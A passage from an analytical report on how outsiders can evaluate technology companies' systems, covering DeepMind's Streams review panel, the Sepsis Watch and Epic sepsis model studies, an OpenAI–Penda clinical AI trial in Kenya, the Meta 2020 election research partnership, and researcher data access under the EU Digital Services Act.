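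The panel was less able to address the question that most concerned the public. In October and November 2015, before the panel existed, the Royal Free hospital trust in London had sent DeepMind identifiable records of 1.6 million patients so that the company could test Streams. The reviewers read the unredacted contracts and commissioned a legal opinion. The lawyer concluded that DeepMind had acted only as a *data processor*, a company that handles data on someone else's instructions, and had not breached confidence. Any failure to protect patients' data during testing was therefore the hospital's responsibility. Although the panel's members were free to say what they liked about DeepMind, they had little to say about the decision to send the records, because they had no role in reviewing the hospital and had not discussed the matter with it.

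The Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator, had the power to investigate the hospital. In the same week that the panel reported, she ruled that the Royal Free had failed to comply with data protection law. The privacy campaign group medConfidential thought the panel had been too lenient. It argued that DeepMind itself was in breach and could have tested Streams without confidential patient data, using existing methods. The regulator's ruling against the hospital supports the panel's legal opinion, but the criticism about testing does not depend on who was legally responsible. DeepMind later admitted that it had underestimated the complexity of the rules on patient data and had thought too little about being accountable to patients.

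Quartz's *Even the experts probing DeepMind aren't clear how it uses health data* reported that at a press briefing, the reviewers did not seem entirely sure how DeepMind used AI on health data. Part-time reviewers may struggle to understand a technical company even with broad access, particularly in their first year. The panel concluded that one-year appointments were too short.

The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) examined how the unit planned to make money in its second report. It urged the company to explain its business model publicly and to avoid locking hospitals into its software. It also asked whether DeepMind Health could keep its promises if its leadership changed or if Alphabet, which owns both DeepMind and Google, told it to do something else. The panel recommended finding ways to make those commitments last.

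The same report describes changes to the panel's terms. Members would receive £6,157 a year, because unpaid work had become hard to sustain for people whose employers did not donate their time. DeepMind's head of applied AI would have the final say on new members. DeepMind also asked for at least five working days' notice of anything the panel planned to publish outside its annual report, and a chance to respond. This gave members less freedom than in the first year, when they could speak to the press at any time.

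Five months later, Hassabis, Suleyman and King (2018) announced in *Scaling Streams with Google* that the Streams team would move to Google. They promised that hospitals would keep control of patient data but did not mention the panel. Research Professional News reported that the move would end the panel. DeepMind said the panel was too focused on the UK and "unlikely to be the right structure" for an international business, according to Silicon UK's *Google To Take Over Controversial NHS App*. That is a reasonable argument for changing the panel but a weaker one for not replacing it. According to Medical Device Network, Google announced no plans to create a similar body or to publish its NHS contracts as DeepMind had done.

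The regulator's conditions were harder to drop than the panel. ITPro's *Review agrees that DeepMind-NHS deal "lacked clarity"* reports that the Information Commissioner, after her ruling, required the Royal Free to commission an audit of Streams and kept the right to publish the results. The law firm Linklaters carried out the audit in 2018 and found the hospital's use of the app lawful, but recommended improvements. When the team moved to Google, the regulator said it expected the measures in its audits to remain in place. The panel had broader access than the auditors and more freedom to choose its topics, but the company could abolish it.

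The panel also ended before anyone had published a full evaluation of whether Streams helped patients. Connell and colleagues published one in 2019, *Evaluation of a digitally-enabled care pathway for acute kidney injury management in hospital emergency admissions*. They found that staff recognised kidney injury more reliably, but found no clear improvement in how many patients recovered kidney function.

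### Watching nurses use Sepsis Watch

Duke developed Sepsis Watch for its own emergency department. Every hour, a machine-learning model estimates each adult patient's risk of sepsis from their electronic record. A nurse from the hospital's rapid response team monitors the app on an iPad, where patients with a score above 60% appear in red. The nurse phones the patient's emergency physician, who decides whether to start treatment. The nurse may not diagnose sepsis or begin treatment independently.

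The hospital had a nurse screen the new alerts to spare doctors the problems of an earlier warning system that had failed. That system had produced more than 100 pop-ups a day for some high-risk patients, and staff had cancelled 86% of its notifications, according to *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019).

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist at the research institute Data & Society, started her study while Duke was still developing the tool. *The Stakes of Uncertainty* (Elish 2018) draws on about 20 hours of interviews and about 15 hours of observation in the emergency department and a cardiac intensive care unit. By the time Sendak and colleagues wrote their paper, the study had grown to 27 interviews and more than 30 hours of observation. Because she started early, Elish could describe the planning, which Fussey and Murray had largely missed in London.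 Before the tool went live, she heard clinicians worry about a flood of new alerts. She also learned that the team had deliberately chosen a modest goal, to manage sepsis better rather than to reduce deaths.

Duke Health funded the tool, while three outside funders, including the MacArthur Foundation, supported Data & Society's research. According to Sendak and colleagues, the funders had no part in preparing the paper.

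The writing was less independent of the developers. Elish was one of the paper's nine authors, most of whom were Duke staff, and they described themselves as part of the team that developed and evaluated Sepsis Watch. Duke also had a commercial interest in the model, which it licensed to a company called Cohere Med in July 2019, according to a fact sheet reproduced in the paper. These ties don't make the observations wrong, and working closely with the team probably gave Elish better access. But the paper is best read as a joint account by the developers and an observer. It describes the funding and the ethics approval but doesn't state whether Duke could ask for changes to Elish's own publications.

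Duke's feedback on a draft is visible in one case. A project lead who read an earlier version of Elish's 2018 paper stressed that the team knew only that the model could predict a patient's first episode of sepsis before any transfer to intensive care. Using it in other hospitals or wards would require more testing. Elish printed the comment in the paper and attributed it to the project lead, so readers can see what the host added. They often can't when a host comments privately.

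The main findings appeared in *Repairing Innovation*, a 2020 Data & Society report by Elish and Watkins. They argued that Sepsis Watch disrupted how hospital staff worked together, and that nurses did most of the repair work. Nurses now phoned doctors to suggest that a patient might have sepsis, which reversed the usual hierarchy. These nurses had not seen the patients, and some doctors felt the calls interfered with their professional judgment, according to a summary by Royer (2020), in *Repairing Innovation*.

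Before phoning doctors, the nurses began opening the patient's full record so that they could describe the whole case and answer questions, a step the designers had not planned. They also learned how to time and phrase their calls so that busy doctors would listen. *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* quotes one of the nurses, Dina Sarro, who said that when doctors asked why the system had flagged a patient, "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm".

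Standard accuracy figures don't measure this work. At the chosen threshold, 20% of the model's high-risk warnings were correct, so a nurse who phoned about every warning would make roughly four unnecessary calls for each necessary one. Whether a doctor takes the next call seriously depends partly on how the nurse handled the previous ones. Another hospital could get much worse results from the same model, at the same accuracy, if it assigned the calls to staff with less experience or time.

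Hospital managers told Elish and Watkins that care for sepsis patients had improved dramatically. According to Royer's summary, the two observers wondered whether the phone calls had helped simply by keeping sepsis in doctors' minds. The hospital could have tested this by comparing Sepsis Watch with regular reminder calls from nurses who didn't have the model's scores. The result would matter in practice because reminder calls may be cheaper than a machine-learning system.

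Thirty hours of observation at one hospital cannot show how often any of this happened, or whether patients did better. Duke had registered a clinical trial to measure the effect on care, and the plan in Veeva's *Implementation and Evaluations of Sepsis Watch* also included interviews, surveys and observation of clinicians. More recently, Valan, Prakash and colleagues tested the model in the emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system, in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (2025). In medicine, *external validation* means testing a model on patients from somewhere other than where it was developed. The testers need not be outsiders, and several of these researchers came from the Duke team.

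Nurses at other hospitals have described similar problems without any researcher present. In Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada, recalls a sepsis alert for an elderly woman who had just arrived by ambulance. A senior nurse acted on the alert at once, but it conflicted with what Hart found when he examined the patient. One account can't show how often such conflicts occur, but it suggests that observers should look for them.

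### Testing Epic's model without Epic's permission

The University of Michigan researchers could study Epic's sepsis model without an invitation from the vendor because the university's own hospitals already used it. The model was running in hundreds of US hospitals, but there was little independent evidence of how well it worked, and outsiders could not fully inspect it because it was proprietary. ContagionLive's *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Tool Raises Questions About Proprietary Tools* reported that the lead investigator, Karandeep Singh, wanted to better understand how such tools work.

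*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the scores from Epic's sepsis model with what had happened to patients. The study covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these stays, or about 7%. The researchers counted a score of six or more as an alert, a threshold within the range Epic recommended.

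| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Sepsis cases that the model flagged | 843 of 2,552 (33%) |
| Sepsis cases that it missed | 1,709 of 2,552 (67%) |
| Hospital stays with an alert | 6,971 of 38,455 (18%) |
| Alerted stays in which the patient had sepsis | 843 of 6,971 (12%) |
| Flagged sepsis cases in which clinicians had not given antibiotics promptly | 183 |

The first row is the model's *sensitivity*, the share of real cases it finds. The last row may matter most to a hospital deciding whether to use the tool, because an alert adds little if the doctor has already started treatment. By this count, about one in 38 stays with an alert involved a patient with sepsis whom clinicians had not treated promptly.

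The researchers also calculated the probability that the model would give a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scores would give a probability of 0.5. The model's was 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

Epic replied that the researchers had not allowed for the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. It also said that their threshold suited a team that wanted to catch as many cases as possible, and that a higher one would give doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. Both points are reasonable, but a higher threshold could only lower the share of sepsis cases the model catches, which was already just a third. The result also depended on how the researchers defined sepsis and when it began, and another hospital with different patients could get different numbers.

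In October 2022, the health news outlet STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model and was advising hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. The change fits Epic's argument about local tuning, but it also suggests the original version needed more than a different threshold.

Later research at the same university also raised the concern that a model may appear to predict sepsis when it is picking up signs that a doctor already suspects it, such as an order for a blood test. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a test that used only data from before patients with sepsis received tests or treatment, in which the proprietary software did no better than a coin toss. Researchers can run such a test only if the records show when each order was placed, so observers have good reason to ask for timestamps as well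 as final outcomes.

The Michigan hospital's own systems already stored the model's scores along with each patient's diagnosis and treatment, so the researchers did not need Epic to supply data or agree to the study. They did need approval under the university's rules on research ethics and patient privacy. They could not see everything inside the model, but they could still count how many cases it missed.

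A vendor with no control over a hospital's records can still use its contract to forbid the hospital to discuss its software. In the US, health record companies used to include confidentiality clauses that made customers reluctant to share screenshots or describe safety problems. Congress addressed this in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, and the federal health department set out the details in a rule it finalised in 2020.

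Under the rule, developers of certified health software generally may not stop anyone from communicating about its usability, its security, users' experiences with it or how people have used it. They also may not enforce older contract terms that conflict with the rule. Some communications, such as reports of hazards to a government agency or a patient safety organisation, have stronger protection. A developer that breaks the rule can lose its certification, and many hospitals need certified software to qualify for full federal payments.

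Developers may still restrict some communications. They can protect source code and other parts of the software that users do not see, set limited conditions on sharing screenshots, and require confidentiality during pre-release testing and from their own employees and contractors. A hospital researcher can therefore publish how often an alert was wrong but may not be free to publish the code that produced it. A researcher who becomes the vendor's contractor loses some of this protection and may be less free to speak.

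The rule applies only to developers of certified health software. It may not cover a start-up that sells a hospital a separate AI tool, and it does not cover the developer of a general-purpose model unrelated to health records. It also does not require a hospital to let its researchers investigate. A hospital that has spent a lot on a system may not want to find out that it performs badly.

### A company studies its own tool in Kenya

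The Kenyan study tested AI Consult, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o model to check clinicians' work during ordinary visits. The tool reviews the notes at several points as the clinician fills in the patient's electronic record. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for advice the clinician may want to consider, and red for a possible safety issue. The clinician must look at a red warning before continuing, but still decides what to do.

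Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits at 15 Penda clinics in Nairobi, where some clinicians had access to the AI Consult tool and others did not. The team asked 108 outside physicians to review the records of 5,666 randomly selected visits for mistakes. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

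These are relative reductions, so they do not mean that the tool prevented an error in 16 of every 100 visits. But Penda sees many patients, and the researchers estimated that using the tool across the chain would prevent diagnostic errors in about 22,000 visits a year. They also found that encouraging clinicians to use the tool, including through coaching from colleagues, mattered for the results, so the study, like the one at Duke, tested the software together with the people supporting it.

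All the authors worked for Penda or OpenAI. That gave them access to the records and clinics, and let them adjust the tool before the main comparison. It also meant that the two companies with the most to gain from a good result designed the study, analysed it and decided when to publish. Outside physicians judged the errors, which was a useful protection, but they did not control the rest of the study. In medicine generally, industry-funded trials tend to report more favourable results.

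The physicians also judged visits from the written records, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, so some of the apparent improvement, particularly in how clinicians recorded patients' histories, could reflect better documentation rather than better care. Patients' own reports provide a partial check. In follow-up, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference too small to rule out chance. Most patients at primary care clinics recover anyway, so a study must include very many patients, or focus on the sickest, to detect a benefit.

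PATH, a global health nonprofit, set up a separate randomised trial of AI Consult at Penda to measure the effect on patients' health. Measuring health matters at least as much as having a different evaluator, because a drop in recorded errors would be worth much less if patients recovered at the same rate.

### Medicine's publication rules and their gaps

Unpublished unfavourable results have been a problem in medical research for decades. In 2005 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), a group of leading journals, began requiring researchers to register a clinical trial publicly if they wanted to publish it. Researchers must now register before enrolling the first patient. The entry states what they will measure, so readers can later see whether the results went unpublished or the researchers switched to a more flattering outcome. US law also requires many drug and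 medical device trials to report their results in a public database, usually within a year of collecting the main data.

Registration makes it much harder for a company to abandon a trial quietly, because the public entry remains even if the trial stops early. Duke's team went further by setting targets for improvement in advance and discussing whether to switch Sepsis Watch off if it missed them. A separate board, which included senior clinical researchers and the hospital's chief nursing officer, monitored safety.

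The journal editors also advise researchers not to sign agreements with sponsors that limit their access to a study's data, or their freedom to analyse it and publish when and where they choose. A publication veto would conflict with this advice. However, the editors have no authority over a company that does not need their journals. OpenAI and Penda first released their study as a preprint, which requires no journal's approval.

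Vasey and colleagues (2022) developed DECIDE-AI, a reporting guideline for early tests of AI decision tools with real patients. It has 17 AI-specific items and ten general ones. Researchers should describe who used the tool, how they learned to use it, how often they followed its advice, and what errors or safety problems occurred. A careful report on Sepsis Watch that followed this guideline would probably have mentioned that nurses opened patients' records before calling doctors. But DECIDE-AI covers only reporting. It gives nobody a right to enter a hospital, and it has no effect if the hospital decides not to publish.

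Many uses of clinical AI fall outside these rules. Under the editors' definition, a clinical trial assigns people to a treatment or other intervention to study its effect on health. Wong and colleagues looked back at existing records, so they did not have to register. Korom and colleagues described their work as a quality improvement study. Hospitals commonly use that label for changes to their own services, and it often involves lighter requirements than a trial. Sendak also described the introduction of Sepsis Watch as quality improvement, but Duke still registered a trial. Most often, a hospital switches on a new tool without planning any study, so there is nothing to register.

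Regulators have begun to run their own supervised tests. The UK medicines and medical devices regulator started the AI Airlock in 2024 to work out how to regulate AI medical devices that do not fit existing rules. Companies apply, and the regulator selects products and tests them with the developers and health service staff, partly in simulated settings. It chose seven technologies for a second phase in 2025. The regulator publishes its findings, so a company cannot decide alone whether the public hears about a problem. However, the programme exists mainly to improve regulation, and including a product in it does not give independent researchers access to hospitals already using that product.

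A Utah state programme lets companies try out AI services that existing rules would block. Under an agreement announced in January 2026, Doctronic's AI system can renew prescriptions for many common medicines. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system handles that class without prior review. This is a sensible way to limit early harm, and it produces records that an outside evaluator would want to see. Since the agreement is between the state and the company, an evaluator would need one of them to share those records.

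## What happens when a platform invites researchers in?

The University of Michigan's researchers could test Epic's sepsis model without Epic's permission because the university's own hospitals kept the records. Researchers who study social media rarely have that option, because a platform runs the software that selects what people see and also holds nearly all the data on how they respond. *Addressing social media platforms' influence on academic research* points out that academics who study other industries can often generate their own data, but platforms have exclusive control of theirs.

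In August 2020 Facebook (now Meta) announced that outside academics would run experiments on its users during the US presidential election. It also invited a professor who had no part in the research to observe how the academics and the company worked together. We therefore know much more about the terms of this study, and how they worked in practice, than about those of most collaborations between companies and academics.

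### Seventeen academics and no pay

Meta's researchers started the project by approaching two political communication scholars, Joshua Tucker of New York University and Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin, according to William & Mary's *Is seeing believing?* (2023). Both chaired committees at Social Science One, a consortium that Facebook helped found so that academics could use its data. Stroud and Tucker then chose 15 colleagues. Facebook said it had not selected the researchers, which is true of the 15 but less clearly true of the two leaders.

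Under the terms Facebook announced, the company would not pay the academics. Both sides would write down their hypotheses and planned analyses before the studies began, a practice called *preregistration*, and publish these plans with the results. Facebook could review drafts and remove confidential or personal information, but it could not block publication. The contract was public.

*The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025), one of the project's later papers, gives a fuller account of who did what. Meta's staff wrote the code that turned raw platform records into usable datasets, and the academics reviewed and approved it. Both teams analysed the data. The academics wrote the papers with comments from Meta's researchers, and the lead academic authors had the final say over the analysis plan, the text and publication. Meta paid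 for recruitment, participants' fees and data collection, while universities and foundations covered other costs such as research assistants.

Refusing Meta's money made the academics on the election team harder to accuse of bias, but also more dependent on the company's staff. Academics who work with a platform often become its temporary employees, which lets them handle raw data on individual users. The election team didn't want that tie, so they had to rely on Meta's employees. They could read the code and watch over a shared screen while a Meta researcher ran an analysis, but they could not explore the raw records on their own computers.

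### The observer

Michael Wagner, a professor of journalism at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, was the project's official observer, or rapporteur. He started attending meetings in June 2020, before data collection began, so he could watch the team plan the studies.

In *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, Hendrix (2023) interviewed Wagner about what he had seen. Wagner had observed more than 500 hours of meetings, including 350 online meetings and two days of meetings in person. The academics held some of these meetings without Meta. He had also conducted 41 interviews with people on the two teams, and he could read emails, drafts, the project's governing documents and the journals' reviews of the papers.

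Facebook had asked him to comment publicly on the process once the project was complete. He published his assessment before then, in *Science* in July 2023, alongside the first results.

### What the experiments found

The researchers recruited people through notices at the top of Facebook and Instagram feeds. On Facebook, 193,880 of the 14.6 million people invited agreed to take part, or about 1.3%. The researchers weighted the results to resemble the platform's users, but weighting cannot remove every difference between people who join such a study and people who ignore it.

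Each experiment changed what one randomly chosen group saw and compared that group with one whose feeds stayed the same. In the deactivation study, the comparison group was people who left for only a week. Three of the first four papers, published in July 2023, reported such experiments, which ran for about three months from 24 September 2020. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) summarises their results. The table adds three later experiments, the last from *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026).

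| Change to the user's feed or account | Published | Effect on what people saw or knew | Effect on political attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first, in place of the usual ranking | 2023 | On Facebook, more content from untrustworthy sources but less uncivil content | No significant change in polarisation |
| No reshared posts | 2023 | Less political news, and some sign that people knew less about the news | No significant change in polarisation |
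| About a third less content from like-minded sources | 2023 | Less uncivil content and misinformation | No measurable change |
| No Facebook or no Instagram for six weeks | 2024 | Less knowledge of the news, but also less belief in misinformation | Close to zero for polarisation |
| No political ads for six weeks | 2026 | No detectable change in political knowledge | No detectable change |
| About 70% less content from untrustworthy sources | 2026 | Average users had seen little of this content to begin with | No measurable change |

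The other paper from July 2023 described what 208 million US adults could have seen on Facebook, what they saw and what they engaged with. Liberals and conservatives were more separated in the news they saw than in the news their friends, pages and groups had posted, and more separated still in what they clicked, liked or shared. Most sources of misinformation had largely conservative audiences.

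### Independence by permission

Wagner called the studies "rigorous, carefully checked, transparent, ethical, and path breaking" and considered the results trustworthy. The two teams often disagreed about methods, and when they did, the academics made the final choice. Meta's researchers readily suggested methods, and Wagner saw no sign that they were withholding suggestions.

But Wagner also concluded that the project should not be a model for later collaborations, because the academics had only "independence by permission". Meta could refuse a request on privacy or legal grounds. It also refused to let the academics design new features. They could test an older kind of feed or remove something from the existing one, but they couldn't build a feed intended to make people less hostile and see whether it worked. Facebook had promised in its announcement not to restrict the researchers' questions,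 which is hard to reconcile with this refusal. A company has understandable reasons not to let outsiders redesign its product during an election, but a regulator would probably most like to know whether a better feed is possible.

Wagner's account of how the academics learned about Meta's data is more ambiguous. Former employees told him that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything more. One team of academics asked for data on who follows whom, which Meta did not provide. After *Science* accepted their paper, one of them said it was a pity they had not had network data. A Meta researcher replied that they could have used a different kind of network data, which another team on the project was already working with.

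Wagner could not tell whether this was evasion or a misunderstanding. Either is a problem for an outside researcher, who has to know what exists before they can ask for it. An observer who spoke only to current staff would probably not have heard the former employees' warning.

### Who decided which papers came first

The team planned at least 16 papers and could not write them all at once, so Meta's researchers recommended finishing the experiments on people's feeds first. The researchers had told Wagner in interviews that these were the least likely to find large effects. As a result, the first headlines were mostly about how little Facebook seemed to matter.

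There were also innocent reasons to start with the experiments. They were quicker to analyse, because the researchers did not have to combine as many sources of data, and leading journals like studies that can establish cause and effect. The academics agreed to the plan. Wagner thought Meta had guided the decision but found no proof of a public relations strategy. He noted that the team could instead have started with a paper broadly describing how information moves through Facebook, and that its lead author needed the publication to get tenure.

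Wagner expected some of the later papers to make Meta look worse. Three years on, that has only partly happened. CSMaP, the New York University centre that Tucker co-directs, says in its *US 2020 Election Study* that people who left Facebook for six weeks reported slightly better emotional health than people who left for one week, a difference of 0.060 standard deviations. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *Research Compendium*, another paper found that covert networks, whose operators hid who they were, had reached at least 37 million US users on Facebook and three million on Instagram. Even for the people exposed, this material made up only about 0.3% of the content they saw.

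But the later experiments on political attitudes found much the same as the early ones, so the order probably affected what the public heard in 2023 more than the overall conclusion about attitudes. The papers were also late. Facebook had hoped for the first ones in mid-2021, and they appeared two years later. Wagner thought this delay had made Meta less likely to change its platforms in time for the 2024 election. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues published their paper in July 2026, nearly six years after the election it describes.

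### Meta's reading of the results

On the day the first papers came out, Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, published his own interpretation in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media*. He wrote that there was little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms "alone" cause harmful polarisation or have meaningful effects on political attitudes, and that the academics had enjoyed "full operational and intellectual independence throughout". He quoted Wagner's summary of the findings but left out Wagner's criticism of the terms.

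Meta had wanted to release this statement before the papers appeared, but waited after Stroud and Tucker objected strongly. The academics had hired their own press team and refused to meet Meta's. Wagner told Hendrix that Clegg's claims went beyond both these papers and the wider research, and that *Science* had also been right to object to them.

Clegg's description of the experiments was mostly accurate. He acknowledged that the questions were not fully settled, and Stroud and Tucker had also said that removing reshared posts did not significantly affect polarisation. But the academics emphasised a different finding. UT Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms in 2020 Election* (2023) reported that algorithms have a "tremendous impact on what people see in their feeds".

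The more serious disagreement is about what a short experiment can rule out. Matthew Gentzkow, a Stanford economist who co-led the study of people who left the platforms, said it could not show whether social media causes polarisation over a decade. *The Politics of Social Media Research* (Hendrix and Barrett, 2024) quotes him as adding that nobody can "roll back the clock" to see a world without Facebook. Suppose for years Facebook's ranking had rewarded politicians who attack their opponents. A person who left Facebook for six weeks would still hear those politicians on television and talk to friends who used Facebook. The damage would affect both groups in the experiment, so comparing them would not reveal it.

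Even studies this large also have limited statistical precision. In the journal version of the study of political ads, Allcott and colleagues could rule out effects larger than 0.043 standard deviations on several outcomes, including how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. They cite an estimate that this gap has grown by 0.021 standard deviations a year in the US since 1978. Six weeks of political ads could therefore have widened the gap by as much as a typical year does, and the experiment might well have missed it. Nothing suggests that the ads did this, but "no detectable effect" doesn't rule out changes that would add up over a decade.

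Hendrix and Barrett consider Facebook's leaked internal documents stronger evidence than the experiments. They cite press reports that the company's own researchers had found ways to reduce polarisation and that executives often declined to use them. Such documents are good evidence of what managers knew and decided, but weaker evidence of how much difference the rejected changes would have made.

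### A news feed that changed during the study

In the experiment with chronological feeds, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) compared people who saw the newest posts first with people who saw Facebook's normal ranking. In September 2024 *Science* published a critique by Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, which pointed out that the ranking had not been normal for much of the experiment. Around the election, Meta made 63 emergency or "break-glass" changes to the news feed, partly to limit false claims of voter fraud, and Guess and colleagues did not report them.

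The original study found 40.9% less content from untrustworthy sources in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Facebook dataset to count views of news articles from more than a thousand sources. From election day until early March 2021, untrustworthy sources' share of views fell by about 24%. They concluded that the emergency changes could explain a considerable part of the original result.

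The size of that part can be estimated roughly. The experiment ran for 90 days, about 50 of them after the election. If the emergency changes caused the whole 24% drop during those 50 days and did not affect the chronological feed, then without them the ranked feed would have contained about 32% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, rather than 41%. Most of the difference would remain. The estimate is approximate because the two studies define untrustworthy content differently and a surge of false claims after the election may have hidden some of the effect.

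The finding on polarisation is harder to adjust. If Facebook's usual ranking divides people more than its emergency ranking did, the experiment could have missed harm that the usual ranking causes, because it compared the chronological feed with the emergency ranking.

The 2023 paper did warn that the results might have been different with another ranking system. Bagchi and colleagues quote this warning but argue that it does not cover a comparison condition that changed partway through the experiment. Meta can also say that the emergency measures were no secret, since The New York Times had reported the company's decision to reverse some of them. But the public still does not know exactly when most of the 63 changes took effect or what each one did. Even when researchers have committed to a plan through preregistration, the platform can still change what they are studying. Bagchi and colleagues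 warn that a company could make such changes to look better during a study, although they offer no evidence that Meta did so in 2020.

Another decision by Meta that autumn cut short the study of political ads. Allcott and colleagues had planned to continue into December, but Meta unexpectedly stopped showing political ads around election day, so they ended their study period on 3 November. They reported this, so readers can take it into account. The disappearance of the ads was also easier to notice than a change in ranking.

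### Is a better partnership the answer?

Kevin Munger, a political scientist at the European University Institute, admires the craft of the experiments but doubts that studies like these can guide policy. In *What did we learn about political communication from the Meta2020 partnership?*, Munger (2024) argues that the project marks the high point of social science on social media and also exposes its limits. The article appeared in *Political Communication* in 2025, after he had worked out the argument in a series of blog posts the previous summer.

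Munger's first objection, in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, is that the results go out of date. He notes that Instagram moved to a much more algorithmic feed in 2021, in response to competition from TikTok. The version of Instagram that the experiment tested no longer existed by the time the results were published, so nobody can repeat the experiment on it, and Meta has shown little interest in repeating it on the new version.

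Munger also questions what the experiments tested. *Do Echo Chambers Cause Echo Chambers?* shows that two of the project's papers use "echo chamber" in different ways. One uses the term for seeing mostly like-minded content, and the other for the social process that leads people to surround themselves with it. A reader who wants to know whether echo chambers cause polarisation could easily combine results about two different things.

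In *Seeing Like a Newsfeed*, Munger suggests comparing the experiments by how far each one changed a person's feed. Suppose Facebook would normally show someone the posts it ranks 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. If the experiment shows them the posts ranked 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 instead, the differences are 2, 3, 4, 7 and 8, and the sum of their squares is 142. A feed with the posts ranked 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 scores 584, a much bigger change. With these scores, researchers could test whether larger changes have larger effects and whether a weak result came from a weak intervention. Meta's staff would have to supply the full ranking for each user.

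Munger concludes that regulators should act before harm occurs rather than wait for studies like these, and perhaps require companies to find out what their products do. He argues that even Meta did not know the answers before the project started. He guesses that the project cost the company $25 million, or about 0.02% of its 2023 revenue, which looks small next to what drug companies must spend on testing. But if nobody understands how a feed affects people, a regulator who acts early may ban a harmless feature or require a useless one. Munger's case for requiring companies to measure their effects seems stronger than his general case for acting early, because the measurements would provide some of the missing knowledge.

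It is also unclear how much Meta knew before the partnership. Wagner says the company did a lot of internal research on similar questions, and its researchers wanted academic partners mainly to make their work more credible. The partnership may have produced new knowledge in some areas and made existing knowledge public in others.

### Faulty data, closed accounts and a discontinued tool

Bagchi and colleagues could check the chronological feed study because they also had data from Social Science One, which Facebook and academics had launched in 2018. Meta neither funded nor reviewed their critique. *Identifying and addressing data asymmetries so as to enable (better) science* describes how technical and legal problems first delayed the Social Science One data. Facebook then decided to alter the figures to protect users' privacy, which made them less detailed and risked biasing the results.

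A worse problem came to light in 2021. Facebook had left out, apparently by accident, US users whose political leanings it could not detect, who made up almost half of its users in the country. By then at least 110 researchers had received the faulty data. Anyone using it to study how partisan Facebook's audience was would have looked mainly at the more partisan half. Facebook supplied corrected data, and the researchers had to recheck their work. Researchers who receive a finished dataset have few ways to notice that people are missing from it.

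The Ad Observatory at New York University tried to avoid this dependence. Its researchers, led by Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy, asked volunteers to install a browser extension that copied the ads they saw on Facebook and the reasons Facebook gave for showing them. Facebook's public ad library offered only basic information, so the volunteers' data helped show whom political advertisers were targeting. In October 2020, while the invited academics' experiments were running, Facebook told the Ad Observatory's team to stop. In August 2021 it disabled their accounts, which also cut off their access to the ad library and to CrowdTangle, Facebook's tool for tracking public posts.

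Facebook's argument was about privacy. It said the extension collected data automatically without Facebook's permission, which its terms forbid, and picked up information about people who had not installed it or agreed to take part. It also cited its obligations under a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. Facebook had good reason to be careful, because in the Cambridge Analytica scandal an academic's app had harvested data on millions of users through their friends, and the company later paid a $5 billion penalty over its privacy failures.

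The researchers replied that the people in question were advertisers, whose ads were already public, and that the extension did not collect personal details about its users or their friends. Samuel Levine, the acting head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, also rejected Facebook's legal argument. He wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the order did not prevent the company from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. Facebook could still reasonably worry about letting any outsider collect data through an extension, but it could have asked for an independent review of the code before it closed the accounts.

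CrowdTangle let journalists and researchers follow how public posts spread on Facebook and Instagram until Meta shut it down on 14 August 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election. A coalition of researchers and campaigners had asked Meta to keep it running, warning that its replacement, the Meta Content Library, lacked important functions and was open to far fewer people. Meta said that CrowdTangle gave an incomplete picture of its platforms, and this was partly right. *The Social Media Industry as a Commercial Determinant of Health* notes that it did not provide key figures such as how many people a post had reached. But even an incomplete tool was valuable if newsrooms could use it on election day, and Meta could have kept both tools running until after the vote.

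Deen Freelon, one of the 17 academics in the election study, has since traced 20 years of access to social media data. According to the University of Pennsylvania's summary of his account, a period of cooperation with academics began in 2020 and ended in 2023, and access always depends on things researchers cannot control. Meta said it had no plans to allow another wave of election research in 2024, according to Hendrix and Barrett. By then, European regulators were investigating whether closing CrowdTangle complied with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, but researchers in the US had no comparable regulator to turn to.

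## What does a legal right to platform data change?

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers a way to obtain a platform's data without the platform's invitation. It covers only services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission, which enforces the law against these services, designates each one as a very large online platform or search engine. The designated services include Facebook, TikTok, X and Google Search, as well as online shops and porn sites.

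Regulators can demand the data they need to check that a designated company is obeying the law. The company must also explain its algorithms to them (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Under Article 40(12), researchers can obtain publicly visible data, such as public posts. Article 40(4) gives *vetted researchers* access to non-public data. A vetted researcher is one a national regulator has approved for a particular project.

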